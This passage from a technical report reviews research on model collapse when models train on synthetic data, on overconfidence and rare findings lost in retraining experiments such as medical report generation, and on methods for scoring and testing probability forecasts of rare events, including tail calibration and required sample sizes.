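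He and colleagues chose the weight to minimize chance errors. If the models also have a repeated bias, human data should count for more. The table continues the illustration with ε = 5%, one human example for every nine synthetic ones, and an event that appears about 100 times in each round's human data. It gives the errors after many rounds as percentages of the event's true frequency.

| Weight on human data | Event settles at | Typical chance error | Typical total error |
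|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (simple mixing) | 66% | 5% | 35% |
| 28% (best for chance errors) | 84% | 5% | 16% |
| 70% | 93% | 7% | 10% |
| 100% | 95% | 10% | 11% |

Here, a weight of 70% on human data still does slightly better than ignoring the synthetic data. For an event with fewer human examples, chance errors would matter more, so the best weight on human data would be lower. Weighting works only if the developer knows which examples are human.

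Another option is to remove the bias from the generator. Diaz Ramos, Luzi and colleagues (2026) worked with tabular data in *Stable and Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Educational Data with Empirical Marginals*. When they repeatedly retrained a neural generator on its own output, capital-gains values in a census dataset became visibly more concentrated within three rounds. Their alternative reproduces each column's observed distribution directly and uses a simple statistical model only for the relationships between columns. It stayed stable over repeated rounds, but it can still get rare combinations wrong because it may miss complex relationships between columns.

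The method also adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy, then sets any negative count to zero. At the default setting, a category with one record ends up with an average count of about 1.6, while a category with ten records stays very close to ten. This small upward bias affects only the rarest categories, and every further round of regeneration would apply it again.

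## Growing confidence and missed rare cases in retraining experiments

Synthetic text usually contains a model's answer but not the probability the model assigned to it. If a model gives a diagnosis a probability of 70% and writes it into a record, that record looks the same as one from a model that gave the diagnosis 100%. A model trained on such records can therefore become more confident than the model that generated them without learning anything new.

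### From a probability to a single answer

Language models usually train by minimizing −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the training text. This loss reaches zero only when p is 1. If a question appears once in the data, a model that fits that example perfectly assigns probability 1 to the recorded answer.

Real training usually doesn't go that far. For example, suppose a certain kind of chest pain comes from a pulled muscle in 70% of patients and from a blood clot in 30%, and the first model has learned both figures correctly. In each round, the model writes one answer, and training moves its probabilities halfway toward that answer.

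If the model always writes its most likely answer, the probability of a pulled muscle rises from 70% to 85% after one round and 92.5% after two, while the probability of a blood clot falls to 7.5%. If the model samples its answer, it has a 30% chance of writing "blood clot" in the first round, which lowers the probability of a pulled muscle to 35%. Across many independent lines of models, the average probability of a pulled muscle stays at 70%, but most lines assign increasingly high probability to one of the two answers.

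| Rounds | Top answers: probability of a pulled muscle | Sampled answers: average probability of a pulled muscle | Sampled answers: average confidence in the favored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 85% | 70% | 79% |
| 2 | 92.5% | 70% | 84% |

After two rounds of sampling, 30% of the lines favor the clot. The favored answer is then correct for 58% of patients on average, although average confidence is 84%. Always writing the top answer keeps accuracy at 70% but raises confidence to 92.5%. Both methods produce overconfidence with one recorded answer to one question, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is slightly larger with sampling.

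Sampling protects minority answers when the data contains many similar cases, as in the earlier example of nurses and doctors. Recording the source model's probabilities next to each answer would also preserve the 30%, but ordinary text doesn't include them.

### Rare findings in medical reports

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made retraining experiments widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text from the previous round's model. The output shifted toward text to which the first model assigned high probability, but later models also produced improbable sequences that the first model would almost never have produced. A long tail in a model's output is therefore not proof that the original rare cases remain, because some of the tail may be accumulated errors.

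He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments on medical data in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They first trained each model on real records, then ran four rounds in which every model trained only on the previous model's output. Each round started from the original pretrained model, so the damage had to come from the data and not from training the same weights repeatedly.

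Their experiment with 9,781 chest X-rays is the closest to the chest-pain example. The model combined an image encoder with Llama-2-7B. Every round used the same real X-rays, and only the reports paired with them changed. The model generated these reports using beam search, so it would seldom mention a finding to which it assigned a low probability. By the fourth round, its vocabulary had shrunk from 8,186 distinct words to 94, and fewer than 1% of its reports were unique.

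The rate of false reassurance, in which the model reported no acute findings although the X-ray showed a critical condition, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. He and colleagues describe the final rate as four in ten reports. If they mean four in ten of all reports, the rate was already close to its maximum, which is the share of X-rays that show a critical condition, because the model was by then calling about 95% of the X-rays normal. Detection of consolidation, edema and enlarged hearts, which are not especially rare in these hospital records, fell below 10%.

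The paper's results for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, conflict. In one passage, detection falls from 82% to 30%. In another, the share of X-rays in which the model identifies a pneumothorax rises from 34.2% to 95.2%, which is also the share it calls normal. A flaw in the scoring might explain this. The scoring used a keyword search that checked for a negation only in the 30 characters before each keyword. In a common phrase such as "no focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", the "no" is more than 30 characters before "pneumothorax", so a normal report could count as a detected pneumothorax. The paper is also inconsistent about detection of pleural effusion, which falls to near zero in one passage and remains stable in the other.

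In a separate experiment, GPT-2 learned to write radiology reports from text alone, starting with 216,307 real reports. By the fourth round, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the reports that the researchers sampled. These are the study's clearest cases of missing rare findings, but the model had lost much more than rare findings, as its vocabulary had fallen from 12,078 words to about 200. The researchers generated the text at a temperature of 0.7 with both top-k and top-p truncation, which together remove rare options quickly. The vocabulary loss also makes it hard to infer which findings a mildly affected model would lose first.

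The larger Qwen3-8B failed in a different way. When it was trained on 1,000 records of glaucoma patients, the number of distinct words it used rose each round, from 11,195 to 37,456, but terms for the types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. Much of the new vocabulary was irrelevant to medicine, like the improbable sequences Shumailov and colleagues found. A generation setting that penalized repeated words may have contributed by pushing the model toward unusual ones.

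Counting how often a rare category appears can also be misleading when the category changes. In the clothing-image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise that the researchers added between rounds scattered the typical bags and moved some images of other items into the bag category.

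He et al. also asked two physicians to edit 100 generated discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable. The physicians changed an average of 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries. This rose to 65% after one round of synthetic training and to about 88% after two or three rounds. The drop in quality is large, but the first model was already poor, so the result may not carry over to models that start out writing usable summaries.

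### The effect of mixing in real reports

He and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment with 5,000 reports per round, of which 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% were real. They judged confidence by comparing the model's perplexity on its own output with its perplexity on real reports. Before any synthetic training, perplexity on real reports was about 5.4. The table gives the results after four rounds. It has two columns for the model's own output because two passages of the paper give different figures.

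| Real share | Perplexity on real reports | Perplexity on own output, first passage | Perplexity on own output, second passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 211.5 | 1.08 | about 1.5 |
| 25% | 8.2 | 1.06 | 1.49 |
| 50% | 6.8 | 1.09 | 1.48 |
| 75% | 6.2 | 1.21 | 1.54 |

Adding 25% real reports removed most of the damage on this measure, and larger shares helped a little more. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a constant share of human data stops the decline. Adding more purely synthetic data did not help. Perplexity on real reports reached 346.6 when the researchers increased the dataset to 25,000 reports by the fourth round. However, the results without real data varied widely, so it isn't clear that the extra data made performance worse.

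The model's own reports recovered much less. In one comparison, the model trained with 25% real reports used only 43 distinct words. In another, a model trained with no real reports used 62. Selecting the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones, and the most unusual real reports, raised the count from 43 to 93. A model can therefore become much better at predicting real reports and still write generic ones, at least at a temperature of 0.7 with truncation. Training data made from that output will contain few of the rare findings that the model could still recognize.

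Mixing in real images also had uneven effects on generated X-rays. With purely synthetic data, the share that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70%, while with half real images it was 53%. But the age distribution was no closer to the original with 25% real images than with none, and 75% reduced the error by only about a quarter.

He and colleagues didn't measure false reassurance in the mixed runs, so these results don't establish how much real data would prevent it. Low perplexity on a model's own output means that the model writes predictable text. A repetitive model will score well however confident its diagnoses are, so perplexity doesn't measure diagnostic confidence. To show overconfidence in the usual sense, the researchers would have needed to compare the probability the model gives to each finding with how often the finding is present. The main experiments used small models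 and datasets, and replaced all real text in every round. They provide strong evidence that this process can remove findings from reports, but not about how quickly a large developer's models would lose them.

### Direct measurements of calibration

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured calibration in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*. They fine-tuned Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on five tasks, with 0–50% of the examples generated by the model itself, and continued some of the mixes for three rounds. They report the following results for the 6.9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with 30% synthetic data.

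| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Accuracy | 24.1% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 18.9% |

ECE more than tripled, and in the first round the excess of confidence over accuracy grew from 5 to 11 percentage points. Du and colleagues conclude that calibration fails before accuracy does. That conclusion depends on the first-round accuracy of 23.8% in this table, but the figure is 19.3% in three other tables that cover the same model, task and synthetic share. If 19.3% is correct, accuracy fell by a fifth in the same round in which ECE first rose, so calibration did not fail first.

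Other parts of the paper are also inconsistent. It reports that calibration changes two to three rounds before accuracy in one place, and one to two rounds before in another. Its formula for the safe share of synthetic data gives about 15% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, but the text reports about 23%. The paper also defines confidence as the probability of the most likely answer, which is hard to apply to a written solution with many steps. Because synthetic examples replaced human ones, some of the harm may have come from having less human data. The rise in ECE is plausible, but this paper alone is a poor basis for estimating its size or timing.

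Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) ran a more careful test in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it twice on each of its answers, and repeated the process for five rounds. They sampled the answers with a top-p of 0.95 and tested every model on the same 600 multiple-choice exam questions.

The starting model was far too confident, with an average confidence of 96.3% and an accuracy of 57.3%. Its confidence had so little room to rise that its ordinary ECE would barely change. The researchers therefore rescaled its probabilities with a temperature that made it roughly calibrated, and applied the same temperature to the later models. After five rounds, average rescaled confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Overall accuracy had hardly changed, at 56.7%, but accuracy among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence had fallen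 from 86.7% to 80.0%.

This is evidence for one of the two kinds of overconfidence, giving wrong answers with high confidence. The effect also carried over from trivia questions to exam questions that the model had not trained on. But 600 questions are too few to test whether the model still gives a 1-in-1,000 event the right probability.

Sumit and colleagues also investigated why confidence rose. They point out that training on samples from a model's own distribution has no systematic effect at first, because the average update is zero:

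Σ_y p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ_y p(y) = 0

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y, and ∇ is the direction in which training changes the model. In the chest-pain example, "pulled muscle" appears 70% of the time, and each appearance pulls the model toward that answer with a strength of 0.3, which is 1 minus the answer's probability. "Blood clot" appears 30% of the time and pulls with a strength of 0.7. Multiplying frequency by strength gives 0.21 for both answers, so the two pulls cancel.

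The balance holds only for a small training step on an exact sample. By the second pass over an answer, the model has already moved toward it, so the answer is no longer a sample from the model's current probabilities. Truncation also upsets the balance. With a top-p of 0.95, the model always writes its most likely token when that token's probability is at least 95%. This was true of 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds, so the model's output included alternatives less often as it became more confident.

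The researchers tested both explanations by changing the procedure. The table shows how much of the entropy in the model's own answers remained from one round to the next, and how far confidence exceeded accuracy on the exam questions after five rounds. A negative figure means underconfidence.

| Procedure | Entropy kept per round | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p 0.95 | 80% | +4.9 points |
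| Two passes, no truncation (one run) | 86% | +2.6 points |
| One pass, top-p 0.95 | 94% | −1.7 points |
| One pass, no truncation (one run) | 100% | −7.3 points |
| Two sampled answers per question, no truncation | 90% | −6.9 points |
| Half of the answers replaced with reference answers | 131% | −19.0 points |

Training twice on the same answer explains most of the entropy loss, and truncation explains the rest. But the model still became underconfident on the exam questions when entropy was kept constant. Reference answers caused even more underconfidence. Adding human data can therefore prevent a model from becoming too sure of its own answers and still leave it miscalibrated.

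Recording two sampled answers per question gives minority answers a better chance of surviving, and it also made the model better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Keeping only the more confident half of the model's answers, however, left it 4.6 points overconfident in a single run, while keeping a random half left it 0.3 points underconfident on average. Filtering synthetic data by the model's own confidence could therefore worsen overconfidence, even when it improves other measures.

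Most of the change in average confidence was easy to reverse. In each round, Sumit and colleagues chose a new temperature that returned the model's average entropy on the exam questions to that of the calibrated first model. This didn't require the correct answers, yet for all but one procedure, the resulting ECE was within 0.01 of what they achieved by fitting the temperature to those answers. Adjusting the temperature is less useful for rare events, because a higher temperature raises small probabilities by the same rule for real possibilities and nonsense, so it can't restore the distinction between them.

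The study was originally designed to test whether calibration worsens before accuracy. One of its three runs supported this and the other two were inconclusive. Accuracy did not clearly decline in any of them. *Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) reports a different order in a 25-round experiment on image labels, where the entropy of the predictions fell first and calibration often failed later. The paper gives no figures for calibration.

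That experiment hardened labels to an extreme degree. Before each round, Zhang sharpened the model's label probabilities with a temperature of 0.1, which would turn a 70–30 split into 99.98% and 0.02%. In a separate test with GPT-2, entropy on a fixed set of prompts fell from 3.48 to 0.78 over ten rounds. Perplexity on human text improved from 30.9 to 23.0 in the first two rounds, then rose to 208. With 10% human text in the training data, entropy partly recovered to 2.21 and perplexity ended at 29.7. A model can evidently become much more certain while its average fit is still improving, which matters for choosing early-warning indicators.

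Overconfidence can also increase when a model reuses its own answers without retraining on them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) mostly used prompts to make two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters review and revise their answers several times, and found that ECE tended to rise. A developer who trains a model on such revised answers could therefore be using text from a process that has already become more overconfident.

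### Training less on confident tokens

Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, propose a remedy that reduces the influence of text the model is already sure of. They observed that a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B gave higher probabilities to tokens in its own output than to tokens in unseen text. They therefore set the training loss to zero for any token whose probability is already above a threshold γ:

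loss = −log p if p ≤ γ, and 0 if p > γ

They call this truncated cross-entropy and usually set γ to 0.9. In the chest-pain example with top answers, the model would still learn from "pulled muscle" when its probability was 70% or 85%, but would stop once it passed 90%. The method limits how certain the model becomes but doesn't preserve the original 70%.

The researchers explain the benefit with a bell curve whose variance shrinks in every round because the generator favors typical values. Training only on values at least a standard deviations from the mean multiplies the variance by

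η(a) = 1 + a φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a))

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the probability of a value below a. If generation removes 10% of the variance each round, leaving out the tenth of the values closest to the mean almost exactly restores it. Leaving out a fifth would make the variance grow by about 12% per round. The researchers saw the same danger in a simulation, where a threshold of 0.85 greatly slowed the loss of variance but a threshold of 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit.

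The researchers tested truncated cross-entropy loss on Llama-3.2-1B and a Gemma 3 model of similar size. In each round, the latest model rewrote all the existing training text and the researchers added a new batch of human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about a sixth over six stages. They then checked whether Llama could distinguish true from false continuations of passages in the oldest batch, which had been rewritten most often. Guessing would score 50%, and they counted anything below 75% as failure. With the ordinary loss, Llama failed between the first and second rounds of rewriting. With truncated cross-entropy, it stayed above the failure threshold for about three rounds, or 2.3 times as long, although the paper's conclusion gives the improvement as 1.7 times.

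The gains on general benchmarks were smaller. After five rounds on a mixture of encyclopedia text, commonsense questions and mathematics, the average score was 2.6 points higher for Llama and 0.8 points higher for Gemma in the results table, though the paper's text gives 3.6% and 0.4%. Some of the benefit also has little to do with synthetic data. On Wikipedia text, the new loss raised Llama's average by 1.9 points before any synthetic training and by 1.7 points after five rounds. For Gemma, the gain fell from 1.3 points to 0.9. The method raised scores throughout, but on these averages it did not slow their decline.

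Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues designed their method to reduce overconfidence but did not measure calibration. Sumit and colleagues measured it in their five-round experiment. With truncated cross-entropy, the model ended 1.9 points underconfident instead of 4.9 points overconfident, with no loss of accuracy. They also tried focal loss, a related method that gradually reduces the weight of confident tokens instead of cutting it off at a threshold. Focal loss made the model better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones but left it 13.2 points underconfident.

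For rare events, truncated cross-entropy can introduce a large error of its own. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 records contain the token "harmless" at the same position and one contains "dangerous", and that the model has learned these proportions correctly. At a probability of 99.9%, "harmless" is above the threshold, so those 999 records no longer affect training. The "dangerous" record still does, and keeps raising the probability of "dangerous" until "harmless" falls back to 90%. With enough training, the model would give "dangerous" a probability of nearly 1 in 10, about a hundred times too high. Short training runs may stop well before then, and neither group tested the loss on outcomes this rare.

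## Scoring probability estimates for rare events

Most scores for probability forecasts average over all cases, so an error in the tail hardly changes them. In the earlier example of a 1-in-1,000 loss that a model puts at 1 in 2,000, the calibration gap is only 0.0005.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is −log of the probability that the model gave to whatever happened. Both are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability q. Stating f instead adds an expected penalty of

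(f − q)² for the Brier score, and

q log(q/f) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − f)) for the log score.

| True probability | Forecast | Added Brier penalty | Added log penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.00000025 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 0.000001 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0.000001 | infinite |

The Brier score penalizes a modest error about an even chance 10,000 times more than halving the probability of the rare loss, while the log score penalizes it only 26 times more. The Brier score also gives the same penalty for ruling the loss out as for doubling its probability. The log score is therefore better for rare events, but its average becomes infinite if a single event occurs that the model gave zero probability. Evaluators often avoid this by setting a minimum probability, but the result then depends on the minimum they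 choose.

A score that relies on another model can even improve when a generator produces too few rare cases. *GRAFT* (2026) compares human text with 1,000 samples from each of three sizes of ELF, a text generator. Common words appeared at close to the human rate, but rare words appeared too seldom, and increasing the model from 105 million to 652 million parameters didn't help with the rarest ones. Perplexity under GPT-2, a standard quality measure, can favor text that avoids rare words because GPT-2 gives them low probability.

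### Why scoring only the disasters fails

Scoring only the cases in which the event happened rewards exaggeration, even though it stops uneventful cases from dominating the average. Because false alarms never count, a forecaster gets the best score by predicting the event with certainty every time, and one who correctly says 1 in 1,000 looks badly wrong whenever the event occurs.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a bell curve with its own mean. One forecaster knew each mean, another knew only the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each correct mean. The table uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, so lower scores are better.

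| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the mean | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Knows only the long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best when only the extreme cases are counted. Lerch and colleagues found that this reversal occurs when outcomes are hard to predict and disappears when the forecaster's information is good enough. They see the same selection of extreme cases in public life. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists who had not warned of it, and a higher court acquitted them in 2015.

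The rate of false reassurance in the chest X-ray experiment has this weakness too, because it is calculated only from X-rays that show a critical condition. A model that called every X-ray critical would have a rate of zero, so the measure is informative only alongside the rate of false alarms.

Evaluators can safely select cases by the forecast, or by anything else known before the outcome. For example, they can take every case where a model's probability was below 1 in 500 and count how often the event happened.

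### Tail calibration

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define tail calibration for numerical outcomes such as rainfall. Let Y be the outcome, t a high threshold, and F(t) the forecast probability that Y is at most t. The first condition concerns how often outcomes exceed the threshold. It uses the occurrence ratio,

P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)],

which divides the actual frequency by the average forecast probability. A ratio of 2 means that extreme events happen twice as often as the forecasts implied.

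The second condition concerns severity. For each outcome above the threshold, the evaluator calculates

Z = (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

For an outcome above the threshold, Z is the share of the forecast's above-threshold probability that falls on values no larger than that outcome. If the forecasts predict severity correctly, the values of Z are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to 1, the extreme outcomes are larger than the forecasts implied. A forecaster is tail calibrated if the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the spread of Z becomes even as the threshold rises toward the highest possible outcome. In practice, evaluators have to stop at a threshold that still leaves enough data above it.

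Suppose a model issues the same rainfall forecast on each of 100,000 days, and the forecast is exactly right about every amount up to 10 mm.

| Rainfall above | Days implied by the forecast | Days observed | Occurrence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1.0 |
| 20 mm | 500 | 600 | 1.2 |
| 50 mm | 50 | 100 | 2.0 |

A standard check divides the forecast distribution into ten equally likely ranges and counts the days in each. The model passes because each range contains exactly 10,000 days, even though it gives a 1-in-1,000 downpour a probability of 1 in 2,000. The occurrence ratio at 10 mm is also perfect. The severity condition at 10 mm detects the error, because 3.3% of the days above 10 mm also exceed 50 mm, twice the 1.7% that the forecast implies.

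Using more ranges would eventually expose this model, but Allen and colleagues show that a forecaster can pass the standard check at any resolution and still fail in the tail. In one example, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the forecaster predicts at random either an even spread from −1 to 1 or one from 0 to 2. The errors cancel exactly in the overall check. But the outcome exceeds 0.9 in 10% of cases, and the two forecasts put that probability at 5% and 55%, an average of 30%. The occurrence ratio is therefore one third.

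Forecasts have to meet both conditions. If a model halves every probability above the threshold, severity looks perfect and the error shows up only in the occurrence ratio. Forecasts can also imply the right number of extreme events but underestimate their severity when they happen.

A tail-calibrated forecast may still be of little use. A forecaster who gives the long-run distribution every day is tail calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish one day from another. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the checks within groups of cases, which would also show whether a model overestimates a risk in one group and underestimates it in another.

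Their diagnostic plot combines the two conditions. For each u between 0 and 1, it shows

R(u) = (number of outcomes above t with Z ≤ u) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t).

Tail-calibrated forecasts produce a curve close to the diagonal, and the curve's height at u = 1 is the occurrence ratio. In the rainfall example, the curve for 10 mm starts and ends on the diagonal but falls below it in between, while the curve for 50 mm ends at 2.

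Allen and colleagues applied these tools to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. The raw forecasts came from 51 runs of a weather model. The researchers corrected them statistically in two ways, one based on a logistic distribution and the other on a generalized extreme value distribution, which is designed for extremes. Both corrections made the forecasts considerably more reliable overall, and the logistic version's average CRPS was about 1% better. But its tail was much too light, so choosing by average score would have meant picking the version that was worse for heavy rain.

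The extreme value version was the only one close to tail calibration, though not at every threshold. It failed the severity test at 5 mm and 10 mm, and narrowly failed the occurrence test at 15 mm. These tests treat all forecasts as independent, but neighboring stations often get heavy rain on the same day, so the tests probably overstate the evidence against every method. The highest threshold, 15 mm, was only moderately extreme, since about one observation in 200 exceeds it.

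### Scores that emphasize the tail

A threshold-weighted score concentrates on extreme values without discarding the uneventful cases. The ordinary CRPS for an outcome y is

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. The threshold-weighted version multiplies the squared term by a weight w(z), such as 1 above a chosen threshold and 0 below it. A forecaster who exaggerates still pays for every false alarm, so the score remains proper. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, it restored the correct order, with 0.018 for the forecaster who knew the mean, 0.019 for the one who knew only the long-run distribution, and 0.575 for the extremist.

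Weighting doesn't create more information about rare events. A single yes-or-no event has only one threshold, so the weighted score is just the Brier score. Lerch and colleagues also simulated comparisons between a correct forecast and an incorrect one. For extreme thresholds, a test based on the ordinary log score detected the difference much more often than tests based on weighted scores. This agrees with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the most powerful test compares the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to all of the data.

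Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that for any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail can come arbitrarily close to the expected score of the true distribution. For example, a forecaster could mix the true distribution with a much heavier-tailed one, giving the latter a weight of one in a million. The score would barely change, but at high enough thresholds nearly all of the forecast probability would come from the heavy tail. Allen and colleagues show that using several scores together doesn't solve the problem. However, the result concerns ever higher thresholds, and for one fixed event, the true probability still has the best expected score under a strictly proper score, if only by a tiny amount.

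A developer can also use weighted scores in training. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues did this in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) for three-day wind forecasts at 124 British weather stations. They counted speeds above 12.5 meters per second, about one observation in 40, as extreme. They trained a simple linear model, a neural network that outputs the parameters of a bell curve cut off at zero, and a generative network that outputs samples. None of the three was tail calibrated after ordinary training on the CRPS.

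The researchers then added a second term to the training objective, either the threshold-weighted CRPS or a direct penalty for poor tail calibration. The penalty measures how far a version of the diagnostic curve lies from the diagonal. The table shows how errors on later data changed compared with ordinary training.

| Model | Added term | Tail calibration error | Overall calibration error | Overall CRPS |
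|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weighted score | −45% | +14% | +0.09% |
| Linear | Direct penalty | −65% | +187% | +4.77% |
| Neural network | Weighted score | −49% | −10% | +0.11% |
| Neural network | Direct penalty | −2% | +16% | +0.12% |
| Generative network | Weighted score | −49% | −1% | +0.15% |
| Generative network | Direct penalty | −57% | +42% | +0.98% |

The weighted score offered the better trade-off because it removed almost half of the tail error with almost no loss of overall accuracy. The direct penalty sometimes reduced tail error more but always made overall calibration worse. The 187% increase in the linear model's overall error is less serious than it sounds, because that error was small to begin with.

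Wessel and colleagues also trained each of the two networks 100 times from different random starting points. The copies had nearly the same average score and overall calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely. For the neural network, it ranged from reasonable to severely wrong. One trained copy is therefore weak evidence about how a training method affects tail calibration, even if the test set is large.

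### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 2,000 to an event whose true rate is 1 in 1,000, and an evaluator wants to detect the error. In 20,000 independent cases, the expected number of occurrences is 10 under the model's forecast and 20 under the true rate. If the evaluator rejects the forecast at 16 or more occurrences, a correct forecast of 1 in 2,000 would be rejected about 5% of the time, and the mistaken one about 84% of the time.

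In general, a test of whether a forecast f is correct when the true rate is q needs about

n = [(1.96 × √(f(1 − f)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − f)]²

cases. The constants correspond to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the error.

| True rate | Forecast | Cases needed | Expected occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 2,000 | 20 |
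| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 20,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 13,000 | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% too low | 730,000 | 730 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 20 million | 20 |

The number of times the event occurs matters more than the number of cases. At any low rate, about 20 occurrences are enough to detect a forecast of half the true rate, but small errors require far more. Comparing average scores is less efficient than counting occurrences. An evaluator would need four or five times as many cases to show that the correct forecast has a better average log score than the halved one.

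Pooling can make the task feasible. An evaluator could test 1,000 different events, each with a probability of about 1 in 1,000, on 20 cases each. If the model's estimates are all half the true probabilities, the pooled count will probably reveal the error. But pooling can't show which estimates are wrong, and errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they did for the 10,000 mishaps.

### Getting a probability from a language model

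A language model outputs probabilities of text. An evaluator can convert these into the probability of an event in several ways, which may give different results.

The method that takes the least compute is to ask a yes-or-no question and read the probability that the model gives to "yes" as the next token. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) used GPT-4o's token probabilities in a forecasting system that achieved a Brier score of 0.186, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. Token probabilities can be small enough to express the chance of a very rare event, but a slight bias toward "yes" can make them badly wrong for such events. An extra half a percentage point hardly matters for an even chance, but it makes a 1-in-1,000 event look six times as likely as it is.

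When a model answers in free text, the evaluator has to add up the probabilities of many wordings of the same event, and counting only the common ones makes the total too low. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats mapping wordings to events as a central difficulty, and notes that token probabilities and self-reported numbers are different measurements.

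With repeated sampling, the evaluator doesn't have to list the wordings in advance. The evaluator has the model write many reports and counts those that mention the event. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates were near zero with a few samples per prompt and stabilized only with more. Three samples will all miss a 1-in-1,000 event 99.7% of the time.

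More efficient methods exist for very rare outputs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, periodically shift sampling toward unfinished texts that seem more likely to lead to the rare output, and use weights to correct for this shift. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion by splitting a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, five steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each give 1 in 100,000. The paper also proposes proper scores for such small probabilities. Both methods estimate how often the model produces an output, but the evaluator still needs real data to check whether that rate is right.

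Sampling can also fail because instruction-tuned models vary their answers too little. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested a model on seven distributions, asking for one outcome per call. The model gave the same answer in over 94% of calls, and in one case all 200 calls produced the same outcome. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed every test when they had to draw each number in a separate call. Some did better when they generated many numbers in one response, because they could adjust later numbers to earlier ones.

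The third approach is to ask the model for a number. People often round percentages to multiples of 5, as *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes, and models may have learned the same habit from their training text. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) points out that a model may use only a few distinct values. Rounding is harmless in the middle of the scale, but rounding to the nearest multiple of 5 turns a 1-in-1,000 risk into 0%. A model that uses whole percentages and avoids zero has to overstate that risk at least tenfold. Asking for odds such as "1 in N" removes the limit on precision but doesn't ensure that the number is right.

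A model could estimate an event's risk at 1% yet never mention it in 10,000 generated reports. Since a later model learns only from the reports, an evaluator who wants to predict the effect of synthetic data should sample with the developer's generation settings.

### Stated forecasts by recent models

Forecasting benchmarks seldom examine very low probabilities closely. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes models as decently calibrated for events below 10% probability. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that, in a test on 1,367 real events, OpenAI's o3 was almost always right when its forecast was below 10% or above 90%. Both results group forecasts of 1 in 1,000 with forecasts of 1 in 20.

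In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used simulated worlds to overcome the shortage of rare events. They paused a city-building game, gave 24 language models a written report of its state, and asked about disasters and other events over the next three to ten game years. They then replayed the game 1,000 times from the same point to estimate the true probabilities, which they could compare directly with the forecasts.

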